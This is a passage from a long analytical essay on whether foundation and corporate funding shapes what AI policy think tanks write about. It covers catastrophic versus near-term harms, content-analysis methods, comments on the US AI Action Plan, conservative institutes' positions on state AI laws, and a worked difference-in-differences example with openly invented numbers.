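Refusing company money makes an institute's criticism of companies easier to believe, but it doesn't reduce the influence of foundations. AI Now says it doesn't let funders dictate what it researches and that its grants are generally not tied to specific projects. But MacArthur gave its $2 million to expand AI Now's work on national security, and critics of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND complained about the same sort of influence. AI Now was already writing about military AI, so MacArthur may have backed a plan it liked.

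Company money and foundation money are also getting harder to tell apart. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. A foundation whose wealth consists of AI shares has much the same interest in the company's success as a corporate donor, though it isn't one in the ordinary sense. AI Now's published rule doesn't make clear whether such a foundation's money would count as company money or foundation money.

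### Comparing like with like

Near-term harms look well funded on the headline figures, but those figures don't show how much money a think tank had to hire people. Humanity AI's $500 million, or $100 million a year, is a pledge that covers everything from schools to the arts. The little over $330 million that Open Philanthropy had put into AI risk in all the years up to October 2023 is money already spent, including on technical research.

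It is fairer to compare institutions that do similar work. Grantable's *Data & Society Research Institute Inc* puts Data & Society's 2024 revenue at $5.9 million. That year or soon after, Open Philanthropy made a $6 million gift to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, about as much as Data & Society received from all sources in 2024. The same foundation's two large grants to CSET totalled $97 million, more than 16 times Data & Society's 2024 revenue.

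CSET, however, writes a great deal about China and says that some of its researchers study present harms, so counting all its money as spending on catastrophic risk would exaggerate the gap. Counting all of Humanity AI's grants as money for work on near-term harms would understate it, because Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations do not specialize in those harms, and another recipient, Partnership on AI, brings companies together with their critics.

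A great deal of philanthropy with "AI" and "humanity" in its description doesn't pay for research on harm. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) announced $73.5 million for 144 organisations and called AI "a powerful new tool to embrace". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December 2025. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* announced another $9.5 million for groups that use AI and promised a further $50 million in 2026. A youth club that uses ChatGPT may benefit from such a grant, but it is unlikely to publish anything critical of OpenAI.

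These counts miss some spending on near-term harms. A trade union that bargains over workplace surveillance, or a civil rights group that sues over biased software, pays for the work from its general budget, and the spending isn't classified as AI policy. The categories also overlap, since a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital is both misuse and a harm to patients today.

The claim about money holds up reasonably well for specialist policy institutes, where the funding gap is too large to be explained by doubtful categories, but it is much weaker for philanthropy as a whole.

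Some of these groups might have less influence on legislation because of their missions as well as their lack of money. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares DAIR's research philosophy with manifesto-style texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears human extinction, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance faster. DAIR wants marginalised communities to lead the development of technology, and to be able to reject a harmful system even when it works. An institute with this mission may prefer to spend an extra million dollars on community organisers rather than lobbyists. AI Now is more interested in legislation, and its leaders advised the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, in 2021.

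Oldenburg and Papyshev also credit critical scholars with informing the EU's AI Act, which they describe as mainly concerned with present harms. If they are right, the side with less money has helped shape one of the world's most important AI laws.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally and tested each step. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

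- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate the debate while they ask to regulate themselves;
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would actually distract anyone. They found the causal claims weakest. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and probably for much of the fear. Technology executives had power before they began discussing extinction, and executives in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. On legislation, they pointed to California, where in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic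 risk.

They do accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI might think this would achieve little.

The California example shows that legislators can deal with present harms while other people talk about extinction, but not how much more they would have done without that talk. An experiment can make that comparison, at least for the public.

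For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

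Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and a dash means they reported no estimate.

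| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one number in the last three rows is negative, whereas most should be if reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it, and its participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely, whatever they had read.

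This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so giving extinction a ten didn't limit how high they could rate discrimination.

Legislators and funders have limited time and money, so attention to one AI risk can leave less for another. A committee that spends its only AI hearing of the spring on loss of control can't use that hearing to examine hiring software, even if every member cares about both. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had this kind of limit in mind when he feared that Congress would give AI "one shot". The experts whom officials consult, and the proposals they bring, could also shift towards catastrophic risks without any change in public concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*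 (2026) therefore treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulators as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit is probably the best example for people who believe that existential risk crowds out near-term harms. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the summit emphasised existential risk, and a summit has a short agenda and a limited guest list. They reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution. That explains the choice of subject, but people worried about present harms still had a smaller part in the meeting. In domestic politics, elected politicians have more reason to follow voters' concerns, and near-term harms account for a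 large share of the AI laws that American states have passed.

The two camps can also work together. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI. But signing a declaration takes little effort, and it doesn't show which problem the signatories would put first if Congress had time for only one bill.

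Crowding out among funders would require that money moved from near-term harms to extinction risk. Coefficient Giving's other large interests include global health and farm animals, so without its AI programme the money might well have gone to malaria nets rather than research on biased software. Ford and MacArthur have different priorities, and they announced Humanity AI more than two years after warnings of extinction made front-page news. Those warnings may even have helped by persuading foundations with no previous interest in AI that they needed a programme on it.

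## How policy papers divide their attention among kinds of AI risk

Content analysis is the usual way to measure how often a group of organizations, such as think tanks, warns about one danger instead of another. Researchers sort a large set of texts into categories by fixed rules and count the results. Grant records and a few well-known reports can't answer this question, because they show only what funders paid for and what some institutes did with the money. Several teams have tried content analysis on writing about AI policy, and their results depend a great deal on the rules they chose.

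### How a content analysis works

A researcher first chooses which documents to study. The best choice is everything that a fixed list of institutions published in a fixed period, or a random sample of it. Selecting only the most alarming reports would make think tanks seem more alarmed than they are.

The next step is to write a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for unclear cases, such as whether a paper about Chinese hackers using AI belongs under misuse or competition. At least two people then code the same documents separately, and the researcher checks how often they agree before counting anything. Language models now do some of this coding, but their work also needs checking.

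Raw agreement exaggerates how reliable the coding is, because coders sometimes agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 85% of documents. If they use six categories equally often, they would agree on about 17% by chance, and kappa is 0.82, which most researchers would accept. If both coders put 80% of the documents into one category and spread the rest evenly, they would agree on about 65% by chance, and kappa falls to 0.57.

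The researcher also has to decide what to count. One paragraph from CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how people write about AI competition, shows how much this decision matters. The table paraphrases the paragraph's five sentences and marks the frames each one mentions.

| Sentence | Claim | Frames mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describing AI as an arms race affects policy, security and international cooperation | Competition |
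| 2 | American leadership in some areas of AI is important, but the technology has a vast range of uses | Competition |
| 3 | Talk of an arms race makes it harder to see which uses deserve priority and how America can shape norms | Competition |
| 4 | Great powers that believe they are in a race may neglect safety and security | Competition, catastrophic risk |
| 5 | A race may discourage cooperation and make miscalculation more likely | Competition, catastrophic risk |

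Coders could classify the paragraph differently without any of them making a mistake. One who labels only its main topic would choose competition, and catastrophic risk would score nothing. One who counts every mention would record competition five times and catastrophic risk twice. One who labels it by the writers' greatest worry could reasonably choose catastrophic risk, because they fear that rival powers will neglect safety and misjudge each other. A simple count would also include the paragraph as another example of race talk, although its writers are criticising race talk.

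Some methods fall between giving each document a single label and counting every mention of a topic. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of committee reports from American state legislatures, gave a topic a score of two if the committee had addressed it substantively. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) divides each law or proposal among ten topics. Donald Trump's executive order on exporting American AI technology got no more than 22% for any one topic, so a single label would have discarded most of that information.

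### The AI Index's count of policy papers

The only regular count of American think-tank writing on AI comes from the AI Index, a yearly collection of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *The AI Index 2021 Report* sorted policy papers from 2019 and 2020 into 17 topics. A research paper, brief or blog post qualified if it dealt with a specific AI issue and made clear recommendations to policymakers. The report labeled a paper's main focus as its primary topic and anything the paper covered briefly as a secondary topic.

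The main text gives the number of organisations as 42, but the appendix gives it as 36 and then lists 42 by name. They are 27 think tanks, policy institutes and academic centres, nine civil society groups and associations, and six companies and consultancies. Without the companies the total is 36, so somebody probably added them late and forgot to correct the sentence. This error doesn't affect the results, but including Google AI, Deloitte and McKinsey alongside RAND, CSET, the Heritage Foundation and AI Now means that the totals do not describe think tanks alone. Stanford HAI also counted its own papers.

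The most common primary topics were innovation and technology, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation. Ethics, equity, privacy and law enforcement were mostly secondary topics. The categories made this result likely by splitting near-term harms among several topics, so it is only weak support for the complaint that institutes neglect those harms. Discrimination came under equity and inclusion, deepfakes under communications and media, policing under justice, and the future of work under labour, while war, trade, national security and autonomous weapons all shared one category.

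Catastrophic risk had no category of its own. The nearest keyword, "human control", came under privacy, safety and security, along with encryption, hacking and the EU's data protection law. A paper on losing control of advanced AI would have fallen into the same category as one on how websites store personal data, so nobody can use these figures to test whether philanthropy has pushed institutes towards writing about catastrophic risk.

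Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) repeated the exercise with 55 organisations, four of them government agencies. It found 284 papers in 2022, 3.2 times as many as in 2018. The table shows the seven most common primary topics.

| Primary topic, 2022 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Industry and regulation | 107 |
| Innovation and technology | 90 |
| Government and public administration | 82 |
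| Privacy, safety and security | 59 |
| Ethics | 39 |
| Equity and inclusion | 34 |
| International affairs and international security | 34 |

Coders evidently didn't limit each paper to one main focus, since they assigned 551 primary labels across all topics, or nearly two per paper. The ranking depends on how finely the topics are divided. Privacy, ethics and equity together have 132 labels, which would put them first, although this total counts any paper with two of these labels twice.

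International affairs and security fell from second place in 2019 and 2020 to joint sixth in 2022. The change in the list of organisations could explain the fall, so it does not necessarily mean that institutes had lost interest in China. Later data might have shown which explanation was right, but the contents list for the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) includes no count of policy papers. The figures therefore stop at about the time ChatGPT appeared, in November 2022, before most of the public argument about extinction and most of the industry's spending on AI campaigns.

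### Races, threats and risks

CSET's study examines the competition frame in more detail, but in journalism rather than policy papers. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for descriptions of AI as a contest, such as an arms race, a "Sputnik moment" or a battle for talent. They recorded whether the writer or speaker used the idea to explain events, used it to argue for change, or criticised it.

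The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. China published its plan to lead the world in AI two years later, so the plan cannot have started this framing. The early peak may have had little to do with China, because the study also counted a business rivalry between two companies as competition. Far fewer journalists were writing about AI in 2015, too, so a small number of articles could have changed the percentage a lot.

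Most uses of the frame explained events. Americans who used it to argue for change most often came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. This fits the arguments that companies and security institutions both gain from talk of a race, though senators have their own reasons for it. CSET called its findings provisional. It had little to gain from them financially, because its main funder, Open Philanthropy, worried more about catastrophe than about China pulling ahead.

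In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examine how American institutions turn AI into a security issue. They distinguish threat language, which identifies an enemy and justifies urgent, exceptional measures such as secrecy, from risk language, which describes conditions that might lead to harm and supports precautions such as monitoring and regulation.

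Researchers applied 30 codes to 25 "speech acts" (documents and public statements by government bodies, technical organisations and the press) and counted how often two codes occurred together. Regulation occurred with risk 66 times and with threat seven times. Militarisation occurred with the code for an adversary 18 times, while regulation did so once. The language of risk and the language of threat therefore seem to go with different policies.

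Government bodies seemed to choose their language according to their structure and mandate. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly described AI in terms of risk, and a State Department statement from 2024 didn't present it as a security problem at all. Technical organisations more often described a danger to all of humanity. This is some of the better evidence that an institution's mission influences how it frames AI, because these departments all answered to the same president and got their money from Congress.

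Twenty-five documents are too few to say much about any one kind of institution. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also searched government websites for documents that dealt explicitly with AI in relation to national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so it was almost inevitable that "security" would be the most common code, with 1,367 uses. The technical material included a statement from the Center for AI Safety and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Both were influential, but a different choice of experts could easily have produced less talk about the fate of humanity.

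### The Harvard study of AI Action Plan comments

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include, and 10,068 people and organisations replied by mid-March. Because companies, campaigners and think tanks were all answering the same question at the same time, their answers are easier to compare than reports on subjects they chose themselves.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the replies closely and used a language model to classify all 10,068. Carvão is a former IBM executive and a venture capital investor. The model had to assign each comment up to two of six worldviews:

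- accelerationists, who want speed and few rules;
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness, transparency and accountability;
- open AI innovators, who favour open-source models and shared data;
- safety advocates, who worry about long-term and catastrophic risks;
- public interest AI, which covers rights, inclusion and public welfare;
- national security hawks, who see AI as a strategic asset.

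The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". They found that industry mostly wanted innovation, American leadership and a federal law to override state ones, while civil society wanted accountability and protection from harm. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination and disagreed about much else. Anthropic was unusual among them in wanting mandatory tests of powerful models.

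The study shows much less about think tanks, because civil society was a catch-all category. It included Brookings, but also JPMorgan, PepsiCo, trade associations and every private individual. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that built a searchable database of the recommendations, estimates that individuals sent around 93% of the submissions. Thousands of letters from worried artists and software engineers would have hidden any pattern among the think tanks. The 45 replies chosen for close reading don't make up for this, since 34 of them came from companies, investors or business associations.

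The codebook also made some choices difficult for the model. It listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but assigned an emphasis on American leadership in international competition to national security hawks. It listed "containment" under both hawks and safety advocates. The researchers themselves described Intel as a safety advocate largely because it recommended secure hardware, which has little to do with the catastrophic risks in their definition.

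To check the coding, Carvão and colleagues compared labels from two language models, which agreed on about 99% of institution types and about 85% of worldviews. They then refined the instructions and corrected some errors by hand. But two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is a weaker test than a comparison with human coders. The researchers also included file names in the model's input. These often identified the sender, so the model may label a letter from Anthropic, for example, partly by the company's reputation.

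Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, analysed the same comments with topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together instead of starting from fixed categories. They also found a clear division between individuals, who worried about what AI would do to people's lives, and other groups, who wrote more about how to develop it. The finished plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns. The gap between business and the public is more believable because two such different methods found it, but neither study separates think tanks funded by foundations from those funded by companies.

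### Eight submissions side by side

Comparing individual submissions can at least separate different kinds of institution. Five of the eight submissions in the table are filings that Carvão and colleagues quote. The other three are from the GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025), a Harvard group whose filing they also discuss, and two technology policy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) and Public Knowledge, which set out its requests in *Hopes and Fears for President Trump’s AI Action Plan*.

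The table gives examples and is not a representative sample. It includes no contract research body like RAND and no large foreign-policy institute. The last column describes each organisation's funding only in broad terms.

| Organisation | Main danger named | Main request | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Rules based on "speculative fear" that hurt start-ups | Punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how developers build it | Investors in its funds, which own shares in AI companies |
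| General Catalyst Institute | Conflicting state laws that start-ups cannot afford to follow | One national standard that overrides state laws | General Catalyst, a venture capital firm |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Burdensome requirements that put American companies at a disadvantage | Narrow export controls and shared research computing | Member businesses |
| Anthropic | Rival states stealing or misusing powerful models | Government tests of models and tighter export controls | Investors and customers |
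| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Government agencies buying biased or bogus AI | Public consultation before agencies adopt AI | Mostly individual donors |
| GETTING-Plurality Research Network | AI that manipulates voters and public debate | Investment in public infrastructure and civic education | Part of Harvard University |
| CDT | AI that people cannot trust and that infringes their rights | Voluntary federal standards and safeguards on government use | Foundations and companies |
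| Public Knowledge | Giving the private sector control of AI's future | Protection for the right to "read and learn" that makes AI training possible | Foundations and companies |

The three organisations that speak for investors or businesses in general treated regulation as the main danger. Anthropic, also a business, named rival states as the main danger and asked for more government involvement. The four nonprofits and academics worried mostly about harm to the public. So far, this is roughly the pattern we would expect if organisations' interests shaped their positions, but they could also have produced it by writing what they sincerely believed.

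Public Knowledge is harder to classify. It feared that the government would give companies control of AI, but its request on training data would help those companies, many of which want to train models on copyrighted work without paying for it. Donations from technology companies could explain the request, but so could the group's campaigns against strict copyright, which began long before companies sold chatbots.

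None of the eight made loss of control over AI its main concern. The wording of the government's request may be partly responsible. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the official archive of the submissions, the plan was meant to identify the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". An organisation that wanted to be heard had good reason to present its preferred policy as a way for America to win. Even CDT, which works on civil liberties, introduced its requests as ways to support "continued American leadership". A coder who counted every mention would record the competition frame in CDT's submission, although its requests are mostly about trust and rights.

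The Harvard group warned that AI's ability to manipulate voting would be an "existential challenge" to free societies and national security. A keyword search for "existential" might classify this warning as one about catastrophic risk, although the group was worried about fabricated scandals and false information about candidates.

Some organisations also expressed their views in their own terms outside the consultation. The think tank New America filed comments in the consultation, and in July 2025 its Open Technology Institute signed a rival document, the People's AI Action Plan. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's aims as public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all. An institution's letters to the White House are therefore not enough to show what it cares about.

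### Linking frames to funders

No published study appears to have coded a large number of think-tank reports by frame and compared the results with each institute's funding. The closest attempts are the AI Index, which counted papers but did not look at who funded them, and Oldenburg and Papyshev's study, which compared the ideas of three camps in depth but used only one founding text for each.

Nobody seems to have measured how think tanks divide their attention among kinds of AI risk, so both sides of the argument about funding claim more than the evidence supports. Critics can show that a foundation paid for work on catastrophic risk, but not that funding increased that work's share of what think tanks publish. Defenders who insist that their institutes cover the whole range of risks have no count to support them either. The lack of a study is also not evidence that funding makes no difference.

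Measuring how policy papers divide their attention among kinds of AI risk would be quite feasible. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) did something similar for journalism in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model picked out the articles that described effects of AI and sorted the harmful effects into established categories of risk. To check the first step, the researchers labelled 300 articles themselves and compared their labels with the model's. The model scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed articles and false alarms.

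They then compared the American coverage with independent ratings of each outlet's politics. Right-leaning outlets gave the most attention to malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning ones focused on social, economic and environmental harm. A study of think tanks could make the same comparison using funding instead of political ratings. It should also record each institute's politics and mission, because a conservative institute might emphasise misuse regardless of who funds it.

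Coders in such a study should not know which institute wrote each report. They would need to record a report's main danger separately from those it mentions in passing, and note whether the writer accepts or criticizes a framing. A blog post should probably count less than a two-year research project. The study would also have to cover several years, because in a shorter sample an institute that published three papers on China during one trade dispute could seem preoccupied with the subject.

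Funding data would be the harder part. The tracker behind the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* covers governments and Pentagon contractors, but not foundations or technology companies, the two kinds of donor central to the dispute over AI. Researchers could add foundation grants from public records, but many corporate gifts stay hidden. They might therefore find a link between foundation money and warnings of catastrophe while missing an equally strong one between company money and warnings about regulation. They would also need the date of each grant, because an institute may have been giving the same warnings for years before it received the money.

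## Whether funders change what institutions say or choose those that already agree

A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe will end up funding researchers who share that fear, whether they already had it or the foundation persuaded them. The date of a grant matters because it can help show whether the researchers held their views before they were funded.

One argument that funders choose institutions that already agree with them is that the people there often held their views before the funding arrived. Founders usually settle an institute's mission before they have many donors, recruits apply to places they agree with, and staff who come to dislike the mission tend to leave. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, has written that his view of AI risk dates from 2010. He thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions,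 everyone will probably die or lose most of their power, though he is less sure once he takes other people's opinions into account. Open Philanthropy took up AI safety several years after 2010, so its money can't have given him the idea.

Muehlhauser recommended grants, though, so his history mainly shows that one funder's worry was long-standing and sincere. It is weak evidence about the researchers who received the money. Jason Matheny is a better example of funders choosing institutions that already agree, because his record helped attract Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND.

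### Conservative institutes and state AI laws

Comparing conservative think tanks is a rough way to check whether donors or missions matter more. They agree on much of politics, and several share donors, but they have disagreed sharply about AI.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Heritage Foundation objected that this would override "legitimate state efforts to curb Big Tech's worst abuses" (Senate Commerce Committee, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*). The Institute for Family Studies, a small research group in Virginia, warned that the moratorium would block state laws against pornographic deepfakes, including deepfakes of children (Senate Commerce Committee, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*). The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes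 to 1 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*).

Other conservatives wanted to try again. In January 2026, 43 groups signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter asking Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws. The signers included the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Mackinac Center, as well as technology trade associations and Build American AI, the industry's campaign group.

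The table shows what two conservative foundations gave to institutes on each side. It draws on Granted AI, Impala's *The Institute for Family Studies*, InfluenceWatch's *Institute for Family Studies* and Common Dreams (2020), a left-wing outlet hostile to these donors. A dash means only that these sources mention no gift.

| Institute | Position on overriding state AI laws | Sarah Scaife Foundation | Bradley Foundation |
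|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Foundation | Against, 2025 | $500,000 in 2023, for a national defence centre | – |
| Institute for Family Studies | Against, 2025 | Gave in 2025, amount not listed | $50,000 to $150,000 a year, 2013–2024 |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | For, 2026 | $475,000 in 2023, general support | Gave in 2019, amount not listed |
| Mackinac Center | For, 2026 | – | $450,000 in 2019 |

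Both foundations therefore paid institutes on both sides. This counts against the simplest theory of influence, that donors decide a think tank's policies. But it's fairly weak evidence, because none of the listed purposes mentions AI. Neither foundation is known to have cared what position its recipients took on state AI laws, whereas a technology company would have cared a great deal.

The records are also patchy. In one database, Bradley's gifts to the Institute for Family Studies would total at least $250,000 between 2020 and 2024, making the foundation one of the institute's three largest recorded donors for those years. Grantable's *The Institute for Family Studies* doesn't list Bradley among the top three, so at least one of the two databases is wrong or incomplete. The largest recorded donor in Grantable's *The Heritage Foundation* is the National Christian Charitable Foundation,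 with $2.0 million. It passes on money from individual donors, so the records don't show who chose to fund Heritage.

The Institute for Family Studies' mission explains its objection to the moratorium quite well. It exists to strengthen marriage and family life and advance the welfare of children, according to Charity Navigator's *The Institute for Family Studies*, and it objected out of concern for laws that protect children. It was already working on online safety before the moratorium was proposed. In 2024, Heritage awarded the institute and another think tank $100,000 to advocate online age checks, as The Daily Signal's *Heritage Foundation Announces 2024 Innovation Prize Award Winners* reports. Heritage evidently funded a cause that the recipients already supported. The award also means that Heritage's and the institute's objections to the moratorium were not completely independent.

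Heritage is harder to predict from its mission, which combines free enterprise and limited government with traditional values. Someone who read only about free enterprise and limited government would have expected it to support preemption. Adam Thierer of R Street, who first proposed the moratorium, thought "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans had made the difference, according to the R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*. Heritage also did not simply favour letting every state write its own rules. Wesley Hodges, the acting director of its technology centre, proposed letting a company charter an AI model in one state, which would prevent other states from imposing conflicting rules on the issues covered by the charter. Congress would add minimum protections for everyone.

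Stop Child Predators is an exception on the other side. Its mission is to protect children, but it signed the letter in favour of preemption. Even so, the White House seems to have thought child safety was central to the disagreement. By June 2026 it was offering Congress federal online-safety laws in exchange for preemption, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026).

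In July 2026, Public First Action, which Anthropic helps to fund, announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies had taken their positions a year earlier, which helps to rule out the project as an influence on them. A conservative group that first warns about AI after receiving some of the $15 million will have a harder time persuading people that it came to this view by itself.

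Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, proposed much the same test in 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) quotes him as saying that conservatives taking liberal money is not inherently wrong, but that scepticism is warranted if they move left as the money arrives.

### How money can matter without dictating a sentence

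A donor who never sees a draft can still influence which papers get written, as with the grants to RAND. If a think tank director has funding for a proposal about chip exports but none for an idea about hiring software, the report on hiring software may never come out.

Hiring has longer-lasting effects. A grant for work on advanced AI brings in people who have studied it. They answer questions from Senate offices, suggest the next project and help choose the next recruit. The institute's priorities could be quite different in five years, even if none of the original staff have changed their minds.

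Funding also affects which institutions grow. The Institute for Family Studies spent about $1.1 million in 2023, so one gift of that size could have doubled its work for a year. Many more legislators would have heard its view of AI, even though that view would not have changed. A funder that backs only people who already agree with it can therefore still change the balance of advice a government receives.

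Muehlhauser has said that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, told his team it didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said that the limits were fuzzy, that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors, and that the main shortage was of promising projects rather than money. Critics replied that people who hear about a big funder's reluctance may never start a project, so the funder never sees what it has discouraged. If they are right, the funder's reluctance could itself cause a shortage of applicants.

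The hardest effect of funding to detect is what researchers leave unsaid for fear of losing a grant. Muehlhauser has pointed to a collection of statements in which his foundation's staff and grantees criticise leading AI companies as evidence that such fears are exaggerated. The collection shows that grantees can criticise a company in which Moskovitz invested, but not how freely they criticise Moskovitz himself or the foundation's choices. It also can't include criticisms that people decided not to publish.

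### A test with invented numbers

To measure influence, a researcher could compare an institute that received a grant with a similar one that did not. The numbers in this example are invented. Each institute publishes 50 papers a year, and the table shows what share concern catastrophic risk.

| | Year before the grant | Year after the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded institute | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
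| Unfunded institute | 10% | 22% | +12 points |

The unfunded institute's rise is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, perhaps because a new AI model had alarmed everybody. Subtracting it leaves the estimated effect of the grant:

(30 − 10) − (22 − 10) = 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It avoids the mistake of crediting the grant with the whole 20 points. With real grants, that mistake could be large. The first grant to RAND in Open Philanthropy's list is from April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when nearly every institute was starting to write more about AI.

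The calculation is valid only if the two institutes would have changed by the same amount without the grant. The eight-point difference is also only four papers out of 50, so one conference could account for all of it. There are three more serious problems.

Suppose the grant paid for new researchers, who wrote 10 of the funded institute's 50 papers, eight of them on catastrophic risk. The existing staff wrote the other 40, seven of them on catastrophic risk. The existing staff's share is 17.5%, up 7.5 points from the previous year, a smaller rise than at the institute that got no grant. The grant changed what the institute publishes, but there is no sign that it changed what anyone thinks. If the new researchers would have written the same eight papers for their previous employers, the grant didn't increase the total number of papers on catastrophic risk either.

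The unfunded institute may be a poor comparison. Suppose it won a large defence contract that year and put its staff to work on drones. Its share of papers on catastrophic risk would then have risen less, making the grant's effect look larger than it was. If a better comparison institute had gone from 10% to 30% without any grant, the estimated effect would be zero. The estimate can also be too low. An unfunded institute might write more about catastrophe because it hopes to get the next grant, so part of the 12 points would be an effect of the foundation's money.

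**An anticipated grant.** Suppose that three years before the grant, the funded institute's share was only 4%, while the other institute's was already 10%. The director may have heard that a foundation was interested in catastrophic risk and commissioned some papers to attract its attention. The money would then have begun to work before it arrived, and starting the comparison three years earlier gives a larger effect:

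(30 − 4) − (22 − 10) = 26 − 12 = 14 percentage points

But perhaps the director had already become worried about AI, and the foundation chose the institute for that reason. In that case, its share would probably have kept rising without a grant, and even eight points overstates the grant's effect. The publication figures would be the same either way, so a researcher would need emails, draft proposals or candid interviews about the director's thinking to tell which happened.

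### Google and New America

Such emails did become public in 2017, during a dispute at New America, a Washington think tank founded in 1999. Barry Lynn ran its Open Markets programme, which studied monopolies and criticised large technology companies. Google and Eric Schmidt's family foundation had given New America a total of $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017). Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had been on New America's founding board, and its main conference room was called the Eric Schmidt Ideas Lab.

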